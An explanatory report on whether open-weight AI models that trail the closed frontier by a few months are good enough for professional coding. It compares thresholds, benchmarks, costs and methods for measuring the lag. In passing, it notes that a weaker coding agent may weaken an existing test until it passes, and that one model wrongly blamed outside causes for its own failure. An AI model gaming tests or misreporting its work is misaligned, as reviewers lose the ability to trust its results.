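# Are open-weight models a few months behind the frontier good enough for professional coding?

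## Open-weight models, coding agents and the question in dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through the developer's products or a paid interface. Programmers now use both kinds for paid work. The strongest closed models come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The strongest open-weight models reach a similar level some months later, usually at a lower price. People disagree about whether these open-weight models are good enough for professional coding, partly because they are answering two different questions.

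### Who makes open-weight models, and what it takes to run one

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking from a firm that tests models independently, counts any model as open if its weights are available to download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, and none came with the account of training data that the definition requires. A company can therefore run and modify these models, but it cannot rebuild them or find out exactly what they were trained on. License terms also vary. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists a license specific to that model, which a company's lawyers will want to read.

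Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) ranked Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, as the top two companies by reputation in June 2026. Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Tencent (Hy) are close competitors. Amazon joined them on December 1, 2026 with Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house.

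Almost none of these will run on a laptop. A model's size in memory is roughly its number of parameters times the space each one takes, which is two bytes in a common 16-bit format and half a byte after compression to 4 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as the Kimi K3 it builds on. That makes 5.6 terabytes uncompressed and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, the figures given by 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report that warns readers not to confuse "downloadable" with "locally runnable." The same arithmetic for the other models gives:

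| Model | Maker | Parameters | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |
| Qwen3.8, large version | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 387 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 377 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 276 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 14 GB |

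Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to produce each piece of text. This saves computation, but all the parameters must still be available because the next piece may need different ones.

Only the last model in the table would fit on a well-equipped laptop, and it is much weaker. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of 20 and Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46 on version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. On an earlier version of the index, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 below. Small models do improve. An August 2025 analysis listed on *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier of a year or less before. But claims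 that open models are a few months behind nearly always refer to models that need one or more servers.

So most users rent access to open-weight models from inference providers, which run them on their own hardware. Closed developers sell access in much the same way, but several providers can sell the same open-weight model. A company with the machines and staff can still host a model itself, though this isn't always easy. Ergo works with the usual serving software, but Amazon optimized it for its own chips, and it was unclear how simple it would be at first to run it elsewhere, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

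A model can also be called "open" before anyone can download it. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, sold access immediately, and promised to release the weights on November 4. It did so, but for those twelve days a buyer who needed to run the model in-house was no better off than with a closed model.

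### One bug fix, from request to merged change

A coding agent is a model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it read a codebase, edit files, and run commands and tests until it judges the task done. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The harness supplies it with tools, instructions and context, and carries out the actions that its output calls for. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.

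Suppose an online shop charges too much tax whenever a customer uses a discount code. A programmer describes the problem in a sentence or two. The harness sends this to the model along with standing instructions, a description of the project and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the code, opening and editing files, and running commands. The model first outputs a request to search for "discount." The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then opens two of the files and finds that the tax function calculates tax on the list price.

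The model then writes a test. An order of 100 euros with a 20-euro discount, taxed at 20 percent, should be taxed 16 euros, and the test fails because the shop charges 20. The model edits the function and runs the whole test suite. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because gift cards go through the same function. A gift card is a means of payment, so it should not reduce the tax. The model narrows its fix, and once all the tests pass, it writes a short summary and stops.

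The agent's work then goes to a human reviewer as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code. The reviewer remembers that the refund page has its own copy of the tax calculation and asks for the same correction there. After the agent revises its work, the reviewer approves the change and merges it into the product. The company is paying for an accepted change, and it doesn't have one until this point.

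The agent's part of such a job often takes little time. Amazon (2026) measured an average of 14.3 minutes per task for Ergo and 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a set of software tasks from its own business. Even in that time, a weaker model may issue commands that fail, miss the gift cards, weaken the old test until it passes, or stop too early.

Models can be good at one part of this and middling at another. Agent Arena, a public leaderboard, compares each model with the average on signs of success and trouble in real users' sessions, including failed commands, complaints, corrections and explicit confirmations that a task is done. 问舟 reports that, over more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models for running commands reliably but fourth for confirmed success.

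A coding agent's performance also depends on its harness. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, dates the arrival of coding agents fit for daily use to November 2025 and credits two new models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each paired with its developer's harness. A coding score therefore describes a model in a particular setup. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi's launch post reports 65.7 percent for K3.1 Pro and 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon ran the same test and got 63.3 percent for K3.1 Pro. The 2.4-point gap between the two K3.1 Pro scores is larger than the 0.7-point gap between the two models in Kimi's post.

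### The frontier in early December 2026

The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Developers may have stronger models in-house, but nobody outside can buy them, so they do not count here unless stated otherwise.

On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses a statistical method from exam scoring to put models from different years on one scale. Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. In Artificial Analysis's ranking from just before Ergo's release, the strongest open model after Kimi was Tencent's Hy4, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 within a few points of it. Tencent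 had released Hy4's weights on November 20, according to *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (TechNode, 2026). These rankings measure general ability, and the order in coding can differ. On Amazon's software tasks, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.2 by 85.3 to 78.7. That comparison leaves out the newest models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Open models can also outscore closed ones. In October, Franzen reported, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index.

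The distance between open and closed models is commonly stated as a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and best open model on the same day, here 368 minus 337, or 31. The lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a given level after a closed model first reaches it. Raschka measures it from the first day a closed model scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level of Claude Fable 5.1, that was 64 days. By December 3, another 29 days had passed without a better open model, so the level was 93 days old. Both numbers are correct, and either could be meant by "the lag". Other methods and tests give longer figures, up to seven months or more.

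A gap between two models' scores is meaningful only if both scores come from the same version of an index. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models, including Kimi K2.6, at 54 on April 30, six points below GPT-5.5. K2.6's much stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, scores 46 on the current version of the same index because the firm has since changed the tests.

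### Behind the frontier, or good enough for the job

How far open models trail the frontier and whether they are good enough for a job are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the other. Headlines such as AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), written after the release of GLM-5.2, describe the gap between models, but a manager could easily take them to mean that the new model is good enough. A model four months behind may handle everything a company needs if the work is routine, and a model level with the frontier is of little use for work that the frontier model cannot do either.

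Getting from one claim to the other requires a threshold, the level of performance above which a model counts as good enough for a given kind of work. A fixed threshold, such as "as good as Claude Opus 4.5," does not change. A moving threshold rises with the frontier, or with what customers and competitors expect. Fixing the shop's tax bug has a fixed threshold, because the correct tax does not get harder to calculate when Anthropic releases a new model. A company that defends software against attackers who use the latest models faces a moving threshold.

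The answer can depend on whether a buyer's standard is fixed or moves with the frontier. Suppose the closed frontier starts at 100 points and gains 5 a month, and open models follow exactly four months behind. One buyer will always be content with a score of 100, while another wants a model within 10 points of the frontier, however high it rises.

| Month | Closed frontier | Best open model | Fixed threshold: 100 | Moving threshold: frontier minus 10 |
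|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | not met | 90, not met |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | met | 110, not met |
| 8 | 140 | 120 | met | 130, not met |
| 12 | 160 | 140 | met | 150, not met |

The lag is four months in every row. The first buyer can switch to an open model in month 4 and won't need to reconsider, while the second can never switch.

More generally, as long as the frontier keeps rising and the lag stays constant, open models will pass any fixed threshold that closed models have passed, after a delay equal to the lag. If the threshold is instead the frontier of *D* months ago, and so keeps rising, open models can meet it only if the lag is no longer than *D* months. The second buyer's 10 points equal two months of progress, so open models, which are four months behind, fall short. If the buyer had accepted the frontier of six months ago, open models would have qualified from the start.

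Some thresholds rise more slowly than the frontier. If customers' expectations start at 95 points and rise by 2.5 a month, the open model meets them in month 6 and exceeds them after that. The score gap can also grow while the lag stays constant. If the frontier began to gain 10 points a month instead of 5, a four-month lag would soon amount to 40 points instead of 20. One person could then truthfully report that open models were falling further behind in points while another reported no change in months.

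Ergo's results illustrate both kinds of threshold. In Amazon's tests on software tasks whose data it kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 percent on the first attempt. The previous generation of closed models did worse, with 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, at 80.8 and 85.3. A team that was satisfied with GPT-5.5 and has not raised its standards could take this as a reason to switch, and a team that needs to match users of Opus 5.5 could take it as a reason not to. Amazon chose the tasks and tested its own product, so the exact numbers call for some caution, though it did publish the comparisons that Ergo loses. Even if the scores are accurate, they don't settle whether a model that fails about one task in three is good enough, which depends on how quickly someone notices the failures and how much harm they do.

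Some companies have already decided that open-weight models are good enough for professional coding. The British financial company Revolut has replaced its OpenAI and Anthropic coding assistants with GLM, now the default for about 2,000 engineers, according to 千龙网's *中国开源模型在全球产业端加速落地* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Revolut's head of AI infrastructure told the reporters that average coding time had fallen by about 60 percent and the cost of AI calls by almost 90 percent. This claim is about how GLM performs in Revolut's work, so it would hold whether GLM was two months behind Claude or ten. However, it is the company's account of its own decision, and the report does not give the baseline for the 60 percent reduction or the number of GLM's changes that reviewers sent back.

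## Choosing what counts as good enough

Revolut reported that GLM saved time and money, but not what standard the model had to meet before Revolut's engineers started using it. A buyer should set that standard before looking at results, because they may otherwise be tempted to adopt whatever standard an impressive new model has just met. People who argue about open models use at least five standards: whether a model matches a particular older one, whether its first attempt is usually right, whether it helps a developer who reads every line, whether it matches the current frontier, and whether it lowers the cost of an accepted change. The same model can meet some of these standards and fail others.

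### As good as Claude Opus 4.5

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, chose a single closed model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the yardstick. Anthropic released it on November 24, 2025, and using it over the following weeks convinced many programmers that an agent could do real work in Claude Code. In May 2026, Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that open models could be timed by whether and when they became as useful in a coding harness, without relying on debatable benchmarks. He predicted "an explosion in usage" if they did so at prices as low as $5 a month.

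Lambert did not expect an open equivalent soon. Five or six months had passed without one, and he guessed the full wait would be at least twelve months. He thought open models were further behind than their benchmark scores implied, because the best closed models were more robust in real use. Even Google, with far more computing power than any Chinese lab, had no serious competitor to Claude Code and Codex, and he doubted that the open labs would build one when Google had not. He expected companies to use open models mainly for automated business agents and low-cost work.

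The wait was much shorter. Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 on June 13, 2026 and released the weights on June 16. About a week later, Lambert said it had met the threshold. He counted 204 days between the release of Opus 4.5 and the release of GLM-5.2's weights, a little under seven months. This surprised him because he had expected the gap to grow as American labs added computing power.

Lambert's main evidence was that GLM-5.2 felt right as a general agent, which he said of no earlier open model. He ran it in Claude Code through the inference provider Fireworks to help make course material. He ran into some small problems. For example, GLM-5.2 cannot take images, and when Claude Code tried to send one, the session broke until he cleared the context by hand. He also gave weight to praise from researchers and developers he respects.

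That is reasonable evidence that an open model had become useful in the way Opus 4.5 was, but it can't support a figure as exact as 204 days. Lambert admitted he was overdue to try two close rivals, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.1, so an earlier open model may have qualified. The starting date is uncertain too. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, from around the start of 2026, he wrote that the big improvement seemed to come weeks after Opus 4.5's release, and he suspected that a small change to the product was responsible. If he was right, some of what impressed him came from Anthropic's harness, which he also used in his trial of GLM-5.2. Z.ai's plans also cost more than he had specified, starting at $10 a month according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, a long collection of test results and users' reports.

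A reference model is a convenient threshold because it doesn't change and many teams remember how it performed on their own code. A team that used Opus 4.5 can give an open model some of the same tasks and compare how many of each model's changes its reviewers accept.

"As good as" is harder to define when two models have different strengths. Some users quoted by Mowshowitz rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5, others to 4.7 or 4.8. One of them, Andy Timm, found its abilities more uneven than those of Claude or GPT models, even within coding, where it was weaker at discussing ideas for a new feature. Mowshowitz believes that Z.ai trained it heavily on Claude's outputs (distillation), and that models trained this way do well on common tasks but worse on unusual ones. If he is right, GLM-5.2 could match Opus 4.5 on the average task and still fail on unusual tasks that a particular company depends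 on.

Opus 4.5 had limits too. In an early account, Lambert described agents as far easier to use for building new software than for changing production code, where a new feature has to meet the company's quality standards. An open model that has caught up with Opus 4.5 is no help to a team that got poor results from Opus 4.5.

### Right by default

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about almost every major model, describes the same moment in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). He recalls that before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, he found that the result was generally right by default, and using the agent was plainly faster than solving the problem himself.

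The November models, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had improved only gradually. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) attributes the progress to training that rewards a model whenever its code passes an automatic check. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent most of 2025 on this training.

Gradual progress can still feel like a leap, because an agent saves time only above a certain reliability. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand, while briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent gets it wrong, the programmer then has to fix the bug by hand. With an agent that is right 40 percent of the time, the average job takes 66 minutes, which is longer than working without one. With an agent that is right 60 percent of the time, the average falls to 54 minutes.

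Other programmers also date the change to November 2025. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, calls it a key moment and quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Fowler's note also quotes Willison, so it isn't wholly independent of his accounts. The accounts differ on which OpenAI model mattered. Fowler and Willison (January 2026) name GPT-5.2, while Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1, but all of them name Opus 4.5.

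In July 2026, Senko Rašić reached a similar conclusion in *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*, after about a week with Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. He had these two and the leading closed models write small games, then asked K3, Qwen and Claude Fable 5 to build a web application from the same specification. The three applications were very similar. An OpenAI model reviewed the code and rated all three favorably, with Fable slightly ahead. Rašić did not call the open models equal to the frontier, but he judged them good enough for "serious AI-assisted engineering," a level he thinks closed models reached eight or nine months earlier, in October or November 2025. That delay is longer than Lambert's count partly because Rašić tested later models, and he does not say whether GLM-5.2 would have passed.

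His test was to build a new application from a clear specification, which is the kind of job Lambert thought agents were already good at. It reveals little about how well they would work on a large codebase with years of history. Drew Breunig gave a verdict on something closer to everyday work. In a passage quoted by Willison (August 2026), he wrote that Opus, GPT-5.6, K3 "and even GLM" were good enough for most of the code his team needed.

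Reports like these are useful but easy to distort. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October amid allegations of a paid-influencer scandal. Rašić and Breunig had given their opinions of older models before then, but the allegations are a reason not to decide based on enthusiastic posts. A team can measure this threshold itself by counting how many of an agent's first attempts reviewers merge without asking for corrections.

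The measurement is meaningful only if the tasks stay the same. Willison used the coding problems he faced daily in late 2025 as his standard, and he has since added two more turning points.

He dates the next one to June and July 2026, when Fable 5 arrived. In his definition, a "Fable class" model can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines the goal and supplies the tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help fix a display glitch in Safari, it built a screenshot tool and a small logging server to track down the cause. In November he gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimeters. His list includes Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and perhaps Gemini 4 Neon, but no open models.

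This doesn't prove that open models fall short. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October, against 53 each for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on his list. That post's only trial of Kimi was his standard quick test, a set of drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, so he may not have given it a Fable-class job. Some users had seen a step in this direction from GLM-5.2. One told Mowshowitz that it was the first Chinese agent he had seen that could really work toward a goal for hours. Another had it write a JavaScript engine, a very long task, and found that the code was good but that the model lost track of priorities. As of late November, open models may have reached this turning point, but nobody has shown it as clearly as Willison has for closed ones.

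Willison's latest turning point, in September and October, was in 3D modeling and games. He had told an audience in September that making a game fun still took a human. Soon afterward he told Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game "a LOT more fun," and it did, after twelve hours of playtesting and rebalancing. All his examples are closed models. Kimi advertises major advances in 3D modeling for K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that its predecessor, K3, went to the top of a public leaderboard for web front-end code in July, ahead of Fable 5. Building web pages is different from making games, so Kimi's own claim is almost the only evidence of how well its models do in this area.

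### Good enough under close supervision

Some developers set the bar lower. They argue that even the best models cannot yet replace human judgment where sloppy code is unacceptable, so an experienced developer has to read and understand the changes anyway. An agent's ability to work alone for hours then matters less, and it can even do harm by leaving the developer with a mass of code that nobody has followed. A model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is enough for this way of working. It handles the tedious parts, and its limits force the developer to keep jobs small and check them closely. On this view, a developer who already pays for Opus might still pick a small open model for code they need to understand well.

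The Sonnet 4.5 level can be good enough for supervised use even though it was not good enough for Willison. He called Sonnet 4.5 the widely acknowledged best model at the start of November 2025, just before the improvement that persuaded him to use agents every day. He was judging whether the agent saved time on whole problems, while the argument for supervised use is about small jobs and preserving the developer's knowledge of the code.

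Georgi Gerganov's work with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B is a good example of supervised use. In a June 2026 comment that Willison (June 2026) quoted, Gerganov reported using the model almost daily for six weeks on his own computers. He gave it "small mundane tasks" in the open-source projects he helps maintain, with a minimal harness. He called the results not impressive but definitely helpful, and said he would use the model much more if he spent less time reviewing other people's pull requests.

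Its successor is better still, though slow. *Qwen 3.8* (2026), from the developer newsletter Pedal Assist Coding, placed the local version's output somewhere between that of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models, and rejected comparisons with Opus. The model seems to achieve this quality by thinking for a long time before acting. The delay matters more here than elsewhere because a supervising developer is often waiting.

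A team can tell that it has met this threshold if developers can explain every change they merge and still find the work quicker or less tedious than doing it by hand. Reviewers who are tired, new to the codebase or facing thirty changes in one morning will miss mistakes, and a weaker model makes more mistakes for them to catch. The threshold therefore depends on the developer as well as the model, and a company can't assume that a model good enough for its most experienced engineer is good enough for its newest.

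### Level with the current frontier

Most headlines are about parity. Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported the release of K3.1 Pro's weights and put the model close to Opus 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra in coding. In July, Lambert had already called K3 "a true frontier model" in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, though he was relying on the release materials.

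A claim that an open-weight model has reached parity needs to name the closed model it is compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It would therefore be true to say that K3 beat a leading American model on 86 percent of the tests, or that it lost to the best one on about 66 percent. Moonshot also chose which benchmarks to publish.

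Personal experience can be just as ambiguous. Bochinski (2026), in *The Kimi K3 Moment*, ran K3 alongside Claude on his normal coding work in July and could not tell them apart in quality. They also used almost the same amount of text. He does not list the tasks, and he knew which model he was using. Even if his impression is accurate, two models will look identical on any job that is easy for both. His experience is better evidence that K3 was good enough for his work than that it had caught up with Claude.

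A fairer check would give both models the same tasks in the same week, including some that the closed model can only just manage, and would not tell reviewers which model wrote each change. The result would still go out of date quickly. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5, the leader in Willison's comparison. Five days after Moonshot released the weights, Willison was already writing about his work with Fable 5.2, the new leader.

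Customers can't always use the best model. In June, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, and it returned on July 1. During those weeks, an open model only had to be compared with the next-best model a company could buy. Refusals have a similar effect. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from doing security work, and Bochinski argues that this is why GLM-5.2 beat Claude on one security firm's tests. For some jobs, then, an open model that is weaker overall may be the better one available.

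Few companies need parity with the frontier for most of their code, but it is the right threshold for those whose opponents or competitors use the latest models, most clearly in software security. Willison (September 2026) quoted a test in which Anthropic's security researchers gave models 100 tasks in exploiting flaws in compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent of its attempts, against 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. A defender who considered GLM-5.2 good enough in June would by autumn have faced attackers with a freely available model that could carry out attacks GLM-5.2 could not.

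### A lower cost per accepted change

A company that sells software may not care how a model compares with others, so long as finished changes cost less. The economic test counts both the price of the model and the hours people spend on instructions, review and repairs for each accepted change. Breunig's team began to think in these terms because of Fable's price. Each earlier model had cost the same as the last or less and had solved most of the team's problems, so the team had little reason to be choosy. Fable was much better but so expensive that the team "started to think about what work went where."

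Cheap models can fail this test. One user, typebulb, compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 in informal trials and told Mowshowitz that GLM cost more once he counted his own time. He found GLM good at puzzle-like problems, but it struggled with real ones, failed to follow basic instructions and needed a lot of extra setup. Another user, Michał Wadas, had the opposite experience. GLM-5.2 set up custom error pages on a server cluster in two hours for $7.32, the day after Opus 4.8 had failed and wrongly attributed the failure to outside causes. But GLM had found Opus's abandoned attempt in the project's history and inferred that this approach did not work.

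Whether an open model is good enough depends heavily on the baseline, including the settings used. An open model may easily beat a developer working without an agent and still lose to a closed model that solves more tasks correctly. The developer Theo pointed out that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, when set to medium effort, were both cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2, so comparing GLM-5.2 only with their most expensive settings would have given the wrong answer.

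This threshold is the most practical and takes the most work to check, since a company must record its developers' time as well as its AI bill. The answer can also change when prices change, even if no model gets better or worse. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July, then $2 and $10 for the stronger K3.1 Pro in October. Google's introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon was due to end on December 1, doubling its price. A merged change may also contain a mistake that surfaces only months later, after the company has counted the change as a success.

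### Whether the work stays the same

Vlad Ciobanu, one of Mowshowitz's respondents, said that GLM-5.2 had become useful and reliable enough for real work in companies. Mowshowitz replied that this was inevitable if tasks stay mostly the same, because open models keep improving and will be good enough for more and more of them. But he added that this "doesn't hold true if the tasks and standards change."

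Expectations have changed for some people. Willison used to resolve every New Year to take on fewer projects. For 2026 he resolved to be more ambitious and take on as many as he wanted, because the only way to find an agent's limits is to keep pushing until something fails. By November, he expected at least Fable-class ability from a frontier model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying that Fable 5 had turned Claude from a coding agent into a partner in designing the product. Cherny has an obvious interest in saying so, but Willison's experience was similar. A team used to handing over design decisions would find a model at the level of Opus 4.5 a step backward, even if the team would have been delighted with one a year earlier.

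Much programming is maintenance, however, and that changes more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, gave a sense of how much there is in a post that Willison (November 2026) quoted. Other people had used agents to rewrite curl's 185,000 lines of C as 340,000 lines of Rust, another programming language. In the roughly three weeks this took, the real project merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes, and Stenberg expected another 200 in the next month. He was asking whether the copies could keep up, and he doesn't say what tools curl's own developers use. Still, a project with a steady supply of bugs will need much the same work next year, so an open model that is good enough for it now should stay good enough.

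For some maintenance, what counts as good enough does change over time. A few of those curl fixes closed security holes, and customers may lose patience with a bug that takes a week to fix if a competitor's agents fix bugs overnight. The reply to Mowshowitz therefore holds for ordinary bugs, updates and small features, but not for all maintenance work.

Both sides can be right about the same team. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month and an open model can handle 70 of them. A year later, open models can handle 90 of the original 100, but the team has also taken on 60 harder tasks that only the frontier model can do. Open models can now handle 20 more tasks a month, but their share of the team's work has fallen from 70 percent to 56.

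Most companies have both kinds of work, so they may need more than one threshold. The table shows where open models stood in early December 2026.

| Threshold | How to tell | Have open models met it? | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as Claude Opus 4.5 | Reviewers accept as many changes on tasks the team once gave Opus 4.5 | Yes, in Lambert's judgment, since June 2026 | Established products, for teams that were happy with Opus 4.5 |
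| Right by default | Reviewers merge most first attempts without corrections | Yes for everyday tasks, according to several developers; unproven for Fable-class work | Routine features and bug fixes with good automatic tests |
| Good enough under close supervision | Developers can explain every change and still save time or tedium | Yes, even with some laptop-sized models on small tasks | Small maintenance jobs and code that the developer needs to know well |
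| Level with the current frontier | Reviewers who don't know which model wrote the code see no difference, even on hard tasks | No; close on some scores in October, further behind by December | Security, and products that compete on having the most capable agent |
| Lower cost per accepted change | Total spending on the model and people's time, divided by merged changes, goes down | Depends on the team, its tasks and current prices | Large volumes of similar work that is quick to check |

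## Measuring how many months open models are behind

Companies may need an estimate of the lag to predict when an open model will reach a fixed threshold or, if they have to keep up with the frontier, to know how far behind an open model would leave them. In 2026, careful estimates ranged from about two months to ten. Nearly all of them came from subtracting one date from another, but they differed because they were based on different tests, dates and ways of averaging.

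### From a score to a number of days

For each major open release since May 2024, Raschka counted back from the day the weights came out to the first day a closed model had scored as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. These are his results for the best Chinese and the best American open-weight model:

| Open model | Score | Weights public | First closed model at that level | Lag at release | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
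|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | November 4 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | December 1 | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag grows until a better open model arrives, so it is lowest on launch day. Between November 4 and December 3, Kimi's lag averaged about 79 days. A company that plans to keep the same model for six months can expect a longer lag than the launch-day figure for most of that time.

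Ergo's figure matters to companies that can't or won't use Chinese models. For them, the lag in early December was about six months instead of three.

A lag of 93 days means that an open model has reached the level the frontier was at 93 days earlier, not that it will match today's leader in 93 days. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind because it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached in March. By June, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to gain those nine points.

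Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring effort setting, which may be slower or more expensive than the setting a team would use every day.

### How an index combines many tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Weak models all score close to 0 percent and strong ones close to 100, so it can only separate the models in between. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way around this, which joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale. Each model gets a single number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside points won by guessing, the expected score is

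score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. A computer calculates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50 percent on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 73 percent on the same test, which puts it one unit above A. B also scores 50 percent on a hard test, so the hard test is one unit harder than the easy one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, so it is one unit above B and two above A, although A and C have never taken the same test. The formula predicts that C would score 88 percent on the easy test.

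The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. A point has no meaning on its own, and scores shift as new results come in. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about six points below GPT-5. By May 2026, the gap in the refitted index was less than three points, although neither model had changed. Score gaps from different editions of the index are therefore not quite comparable.

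Two models can have the same ECI even though one is better at mathematics and the other at code, so Epoch also calculates a separate index for software engineering.

### Epoch AI's estimate of four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points was roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

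For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates. This average includes the weeks of waiting between open releases, which launch-day figures leave out.

The average lag depends heavily on the "not significantly better" criterion. Because index scores are uncertain, the researchers randomly resampled their benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these refits, so an open model that lost in 94 percent of them would still count as level. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

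Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on November 18, 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out. But the plausible range was 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a rule that allows for uncertainty could easily treat the two as equal and start counting from a later date.

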